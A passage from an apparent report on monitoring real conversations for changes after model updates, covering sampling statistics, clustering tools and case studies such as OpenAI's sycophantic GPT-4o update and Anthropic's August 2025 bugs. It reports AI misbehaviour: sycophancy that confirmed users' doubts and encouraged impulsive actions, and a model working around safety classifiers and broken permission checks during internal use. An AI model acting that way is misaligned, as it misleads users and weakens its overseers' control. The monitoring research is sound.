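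### User reports and shared conversations

A user can report a fault that nobody at the company had thought of. One detailed report may be enough to write a screening question or build a classifier that can show how common the fault is.

Reports alone are a poor measure of how common a fault is. Dobi and colleagues point out that people under-report many harms and that some don't report content they were looking for. Rare problems also produce too few reports to track. At Pinterest, the measured rate of violations was only weakly related to the number of confirmed reports.

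People also can't report a fault they haven't noticed. Sharma and colleagues found above-average approval for potentially harmful conversations, including those in which users seemed to have adopted a false belief. Approval was much lower when users had acted on the assistant's advice in ways that conflicted with their values, and these users often expressed regret.

The mix of feedback can also change because, as Sharma and colleagues note, people may send less feedback about basic failures as models improve, which makes other problems a larger share of the total. Suppose 700 of 1,000 feedback conversations concern basic failures and 50 others show a more serious problem. If the basic failures halve and the other feedback stays the same, the serious problem's share rises from 5% to 7.7%, although it is no more common.

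Feedback does help with comparing models over a long period, because Anthropic keeps it longer than ordinary conversations. This let Sharma and colleagues study more than 500,000 interactions spread over about a year.

Conversations people have agreed to share can be easier to study, but they differ from a developer's own traffic. Tamkin and colleagues found that WildChat contained many requests to write prompts for the image generator Midjourney. Another public collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M, contained more attempts to test what models could and would do.

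A developer could instead ask its own users to volunteer their conversations. If 10,000 people each shared ten conversations a week, a fault that occurs in one conversation in 20,000 would appear about five times a week. Staff could read all five if the volunteers had agreed to it. But as with WildChat, sensitive conversations would probably be under-represented.

### Oversampling small groups

A random sample contains few conversations from a small language, product or region. In the earlier example, refusals rise from 5% to 25% in a language that accounts for 1% of conversations. A sample of 250,000 would contain 2,500 in that language, or ten per topic if there are 250 topics.

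Stratified sampling solves this by drawing a chosen number of conversations from each group. If the analyst draws 100,000 from the small language and 150,000 from the rest, each topic in that language has 400 conversations on average, and refusals rise from 20 to 100. A minimum of 50 would still hide the earlier count, but the increase would be significant after a correction for 250 topics even if that count had been 49 (z = 4.2).

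The analyst then has to weight each group by its real share of traffic to calculate overall figures. After the update, refusals would make up 13% of this sample, but the true overall rate would be 0.01 × 25% + 0.99 × 5% = 5.2%.

The estimate of the overall rate also becomes less precise. The effective sample size is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Here it is about 153,000, so the sample of 250,000 is only as informative about overall traffic as a random sample of about 153,000.

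Oversampling a group works only if the group has enough conversations and the developer has recorded who belongs to it. It also exposes a larger share of a small group's conversations to analysis, and the group's members may be easier to identify.

A developer can also oversample conversations that seem likely to contain a fault. Pinterest is more likely to select content with more views or a higher score from a model that estimates risk. It then weights each selected item to compensate for its chance of selection. Poor risk scores make the resulting estimate less precise, but not systematically too high or too low.

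The same idea can correct for the cases that a screen misses. In the example with 10 million conversations, the developer could keep all 10,090 flagged conversations and a random 1% of the rest, counting each real case in that 1% sample as 100. The sample would include at least one of the ten missed cases only about one time in ten. The estimate would usually be 90 and occasionally 190 or more, averaging the true number, 100. A single case can double the result, so Dobi and colleagues check whether a few heavily weighted items dominate an estimate.

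### Which methods can find which changes

The table compares the methods for changes that affect many answers slightly, changes that are rare and severe, and changes confined to a small group of users. A rare fault that nobody suspects and users don't notice is the hardest to find. Whichever method finds a change, the developer may still need replay or a randomised rollout to tell whether the change came from the model or its users.

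| Method | Many answers change slightly | Rare and severe | Confined to a small group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening before clustering | Rarely useful, because too many conversations pass the screen | Yes, if somebody suspects the fault and enough cases remain | Yes, if somebody suspects the fault and enough accounts are affected |
| Restricted runs without minimums | Little advantage over ordinary runs | Sometimes, if the summaries mention the fault and the cases cluster together | Often, under the same conditions |
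| Dedicated classifiers | Yes, if they measure what changed | Yes, for a known fault with few false alarms | Yes, if the developer divides the results by group |
| User reports and shared conversations | Rarely, because no single answer seems odd | Sometimes, even for an unexpected fault, if users notice it | Sometimes, if members of the group report it |
| Oversampling small groups | No advantage | Only if the fault is concentrated in those groups | Yes, if the developer can identify the group |

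## What was found, missed or found late around actual updates

Anthropic and OpenAI have described several of their updates in enough detail to check these methods against what happened. The record is incomplete because the companies chose what to publish and could not report faults that nobody noticed.

### The launch of computer use

In October 2024 Anthropic released an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could operate a computer. Staff had tried to list the risks and provoke failures before the launch, but did not expect to have found everything. Afterwards, Anthropic used Claude to pick out conversations in which the model had operated a computer, and ran Clio on a large sample of them. Tamkin and colleagues report that the Trust and Safety team used the results to refine its safety measures, understand the harms better and act against accounts that had broken the rules.

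Anthropic didn't describe any of the problems its team found or publish a detection rate, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the search missed. It also published no before-and-after comparison, which would have been difficult because Claude had not operated computers for users before. The team could have compared the first week with later ones, but that would have shown only whether a problem was growing.

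Anthropic's searches before the 2024 US elections are slightly better documented. Staff found harmless uses, such as explaining the American political system. They also found some clusters that they examined further, often with more Clio runs and occasionally by reading conversations. Most of the election-related activity that Anthropic then removed was ordinary campaigning that its rules forbid, such as writing campaign material.

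In another case, Clio found a large cluster of requests for search-engine keywords about a single topic, sent from many accounts that turned out to be working together. Clustering was useful here because no single conversation broke the rules or would have revealed the coordination. But this was a discovery about users rather than the model. Automated accounts send nearly identical requests, which easily form a cluster, whereas a fault in the model can appear in conversations about anything.

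### Usage after Claude 3.7 Sonnet

The second report of Anthropic's Economic Index comes closer to a before-and-after comparison. Anthropic (2025) compared a million conversations from the 11 days after it launched Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a sample from about two months earlier. Clio matched each conversation to one of about 17,000 work tasks on an official US list. The share of computing and mathematical tasks rose by three percentage points, the largest increase of any category. The shares of education and science also rose, and the share of conversations in which people wanted to learn something went from about 23% to 28%.

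Anthropic had expected more use for programming, because the new model did better on programming tests. It offered three possible reasons for the growth in education and science: AI was spreading through the economy, people were applying programming to those fields, or the model had improved in ways nobody expected. The data could not distinguish between these reasons. The figures also measure only what people used Claude for, not how well it answered.

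The method also changed between the two reports. For the earlier one, Anthropic kept only conversations relevant to an occupation, while for the later one it removed only those that safety classifiers had flagged. It also switched the labelling model from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic found that the new filter gave similar results and that the new model labelled more accurately. But more accurate labels can also change the shares, and Anthropic doesn't mention relabelling the earlier conversations. With a million conversations in each sample, chance would rarely move a share by more than about 0.15 percentage points, so the new labelling model is a much more plausible source of error.

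Anthropic also published 630 clusters from the later sample but none from the earlier one, so the comparison relied entirely on the official list of tasks.

Later reports in the series compare usage over longer periods. In September 2025, Anthropic described changes over eight months that coincided with better models and new product features, so it is hard to attribute the changes to any one of them. The January 2026 report compared August with November 2025, just before the release of Claude Opus 4.5. For the June 2026 report, Anthropic (2026) sampled conversations densely enough to show usage by the hour. This could help identify the effects of an update, because an abrupt change in the hour of a release is unlikely to come from the season or the school calendar.

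### A rise in harmful patterns during 2025

Few published studies track how a model behaves, rather than what people use it for, across several releases. Sharma and colleagues did this for disempowerment potential, meaning signs that an assistant might distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. They measured how often it appeared in 1.5 million Claude conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025, about 60% of them with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Severe potential for distorting a user's sense of reality appeared in 0.076% of the conversations, or about 1,140. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development.

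These figures could serve as a baseline for later updates. If the rate of 0.076% rose by a fifth, another sample of the same size would contain about 1,370 severe cases, and the increase would have a z of about 4.5. The accuracy of the ratings is a bigger worry than the sample size. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a person's rating on a scale of none, mild, moderate and severe. This standard is lenient because it accepts "mild" where a person chose "moderate", and the headline rates depend on the boundary between those two levels.

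The team's evidence for the rise during 2025 came from more than 500,000 conversations that users had submitted as feedback. The team rated all of them with the same classification system and prompts, so a change of judge can't explain the increase, which was sharp around June. Risky subjects such as relationships became more common in the feedback (w in the earlier formula), but the rate within those subjects (r) also rose, so the change in subjects can't explain the whole increase.

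However, more users showed signs of vulnerability, such as isolation or acute distress. Sharma and colleagues suggest that people may have become more willing to disclose such problems, or that more vulnerable people had begun to send feedback. They think it less likely that users' lives had become harder. In any of these cases, conversations about relationships in autumn would differ from those in spring, even after correcting for the mix of subjects.

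The timing of the increase only roughly matches the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. A changed model should produce a jump when people start using it, but the increase built up over several months. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the releases alone cannot fully explain it, though the releases may have contributed by changing who used Claude and how. Replaying the spring's conversations through the old and new models would show how much of the increase came from the models answering the same messages differently.

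The study appeared in January 2026, more than half a year after the sharp rise. Its sample was probably large enough to detect the rise sooner. Spread evenly over 15 months, 500,000 conversations would be about 33,000 a month, and a rise from 4% to 5% between two such months would give a z of about 6. A developer running the same classifier every month would probably have seen the increase in the summer of 2025, but Claude Opus 4.5, the model that rated the conversations, did not exist yet, and an older model might have been less reliable.

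Anthropic has since used the results of a similar measurement in training Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (Anthropic, 2026) examined a million conversations and found that in about 6% of them, people wanted advice on what to do next. A classifier found sycophancy, meaning excessive praise or agreement, in 9% of the advice conversations, but in 38% of those about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships, according to a passage that the software developer Willison (2026) quotes on his blog. The overall figure alone would have hidden the two subjects that most needed attention, so this is good evidence for measuring behaviour separately for each topic.

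### OpenAI's flattering update

In the remaining cases, an update or a fault made answers worse. OpenAI's accounts of the flattery and the goblins, and Anthropic's account of the August 2025 bugs, don't mention clustering. We can therefore only infer from how clustering systems work whether they could have helped.

OpenAI released its flattering GPT-4o update over 24 and 25 April 2025. Besides flattering people, the model confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI published no figure for how much more often this happened than before the update.

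The earliest sign came before the release, when some of OpenAI's expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. The fixed tests looked good and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model, so OpenAI released it. Staff watched early use and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they knew something was wrong. They changed the system prompt that night and started restoring the old model on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours.

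OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes had combined badly. One rewarded the model during training for answers that users had rated with a thumbs-up. Together, the changes weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery.

Clustering user requests would almost certainly have missed the change, because people were asking for the same things. Asking of each conversation "Does the assistant praise or agree with the user more than the facts justify?" would probably have caught it, even in the A/B test. If the old model did this in 5% of conversations and the new one in 10% (invented figures), comparing a thousand conversations from each group would give a z-score of about 4.2.

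Somebody could realistically have thought to ask about sycophancy, since OpenAI had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for a while. A general question about what had gone wrong might have been less useful, because many flattered users were presumably satisfied. Staff recognised the problem about two days after the model became public, sooner than a weekly clustering run would have found it.

### Three bugs at once

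The faults of August 2025 took much longer to find. The table shows what Anthropic reported about each of them.

| Fault | Began | Effect on answers | Published size | First fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to servers meant for much longer conversations | 5 August | Generally worse | 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first, 16% in the worst hour | 4 September |
| Some servers had the wrong settings | 25 August | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, obvious errors in code | None | 2 September |
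| New code for choosing the next word exposed an older bug | 25 or 26 August | Sometimes left out the most probable word | None | 4 September |

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic did not open an investigation until late August, about three weeks after the routing error began. On 29 August, a routine change to how the company distributed requests across its servers made the error much more common. Complaints jumped the same day, but nobody immediately connected them with the change. All three faults were active by then and caused different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints did not point to a single cause.

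Anthropic's tests had not shown the decline either, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. The privacy rules then slowed the diagnosis, because engineers often couldn't see the answers they needed to examine.

The routing error would have been hard to see in an overall rate of mistakes. Suppose 5% of normal answers and 20% of misrouted ones contain an obvious mistake. Misrouting 0.8% of requests would then raise the overall rate only from 5% to 5.12%. Comparing two samples of 100,000 answers at those rates would give a z-score of about 1.2, which is well within chance. If 16% of requests were misrouted, the overall rate would be 7.4% and the change would be easy to see, but the error reached that level only in its worst hour.

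Comparing servers would have been far more effective. In the same sample of 100,000, about 800 answers would come from the wrong servers, and 160 of those would contain a mistake instead of the expected 40. That gives a z of about 19 without data from an earlier week. The real z would be lower because the router tended to keep sending a person's follow-up messages to the same wrong server, so the 800 answers would not be independent. The analyst would still need a record of which server produced each answer and a reason to divide the data that way.

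The stray characters are easier to detect. Short English summaries would probably have left them out, but an ordinary program can find them without a language model or thousands of clusters, by counting answers that contain Thai or Chinese characters when the conversation is otherwise in English. Anthropic has since added a test for unexpected characters to its release process.

Clustering would probably have helped least with the bug in choosing words. It had no recognisable symptom, and the same request could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic suspected that the bug affected Claude Sonnet 4 but could not reproduce it on that model, even after extensive investigation. At best, an analyst might have seen slightly more mistakes in many clusters at once.

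Engineers could have seen all of these counts without seeing a conversation, so a system like Clio might have shortened the search despite the privacy rules. They would still have needed some conversations, because reproducing a fault requires an example of it. Anthropic said it would develop better tools for investigating users' feedback without sacrificing their privacy, and would run its quality tests continuously on the systems that serve real users.

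### Claude Code in spring 2026

Several overlapping changes confused Anthropic again in 2026. On 4 March it lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code because some users were waiting a very long time for answers. Internal tests had shown only slightly worse results on most tasks, but users soon complained that the assistant seemed less intelligent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*. Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

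On 26 March Anthropic released another change, which was meant to clear Claude's old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug cleared it again at every later turn, which made Claude seem forgetful and repetitive (Anthropic, quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April. On 16 April it added the line limiting the length of answers, which it removed on 20 April.

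Each change affected different users at different times, and together they looked like a general, inconsistent decline. Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March but at first found them hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback. Neither its tests nor its staff's use of Claude Code reproduced the problems at first.

The memory bug would probably have shown up clearly if an analyst had compared sessions with and without a pause of more than an hour, checking whether the assistant had forgotten or repeated something from earlier in the session. But few people would think to divide sessions by pause length unless they knew about the change of 26 March. A developer could therefore keep a list of every change to its software, note which conversations each should affect, and compare those conversations with the rest. This would work only for changes that reach the conversations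 the developer intended. The routing error of August 2025 would not have been on the list, though the change of 29 August that made it worse would have been.

### The goblins

OpenAI measured ChatGPT's increased use of the word "goblin" early but took months to explain it, which makes the case unusual. In November 2025, after GPT-5.1 launched, users complained that the model was oddly familiar with them. Staff looked for verbal habits that might be responsible, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked them to check for those too. They found that "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers and "gremlin" 52% more common. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time.

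A few months later, users and staff noticed an even larger increase with GPT-5.4. This time OpenAI found that the word was concentrated in answers to people who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality. It traced the habit to a reward that was supposed to make the model sound playful. In 76.2% of the training datasets it examined, that reward tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other answers to the same task.

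The habit had also spread to answers without the personality, probably in part because later training reused some of the model's own writing. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026 and removed the reward. By then it had started training GPT-5.5, which had the same habit. OpenAI therefore had to add an instruction against the habit to Codex, its programming assistant.

Clustering requests would not have helped here either, but counting every word in the answers before and after the update would very likely have worked. If "goblin" appeared in one answer in 10,000 and then became 175% more common, it would appear in about 100 of a million answers from before the update and about 275 of a million from after. The z-score for the difference would be about 9, well above the 4.9 needed when testing 50,000 words. Both counts would also pass a minimum group size of 50.

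Such a list would contain many words that had become more common because of the news or a new product, and somebody would have to sort through them. Even then, a harmless-looking word might get little attention. OpenAI had the 175% figure in November but had not linked it to one personality. It might have found the link then by dividing the answers by personality setting, if the word was already as concentrated in that personality as it was later.

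### The state of direct evidence

Some developers' documents from 2026 report clustering real conversations for other purposes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview describes a study of the model's apparent emotions. Using Tamkin and colleagues' tool, the company clustered Claude.ai conversations to find the kinds that drew positive, negative or neutral reactions from existing models, then used these as starting points for simulated conversations. Clusters of real use also informed 3,170 of the 3,600 tasks in a test of the model's task preferences. This is a sensible way to make tests resemble real use, but it doesn't compare a model's behaviour in real conversations before and after a release.

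Anthropic reports that monitoring its own staff's use of Claude Mythos 5.1 caught rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks. This is direct evidence that a developer can find rare faults in real use, but it doesn't show that clustering can find them, because Anthropic may have checked each session separately.

None of these accounts measures how often a clustering system detects a known change in a model, and neither do Anthropic's published tests of Clio. The closest evidence comes from two related methods: Sheahan's search for points where users became unhappy found known differences between OpenAI's models, and Pope and colleagues identified secretly assigned personas by comparing two models' answers to the same prompts. Neither test shows whether a fault in one conversation in 20,000 would still be visible after Clio summarises the conversations,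 clusters them and drops groups below its minimum size.

A developer could test how well analysts find changes by planting some. It could add a harmless instruction, such as to end each answer with a question, to the system prompt in a small, random share of conversations. Analysts who don't know about the instruction would then look for a difference between two periods. Repeating this with different instructions and shares would show how rare a change can be before the analysts miss it. Some of the tests should contain no planted change, to show how often the analysts report one that isn't there.

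The test would need many repetitions. If the analysts found 14 of 20 planted changes, the true detection rate could plausibly be between about 48% and 85%. Harmless instructions may also be easier to detect than real faults, because the model follows them consistently, whereas the bugs of August 2025 were intermittent.

Past incidents would make a more realistic test. If Anthropic still has the records of which requests went to the wrong servers in August 2025, it could check whether its current system finds those requests without being directed to them. Anthropic has probably deleted most of the conversations, but those that users submitted as feedback may still exist.
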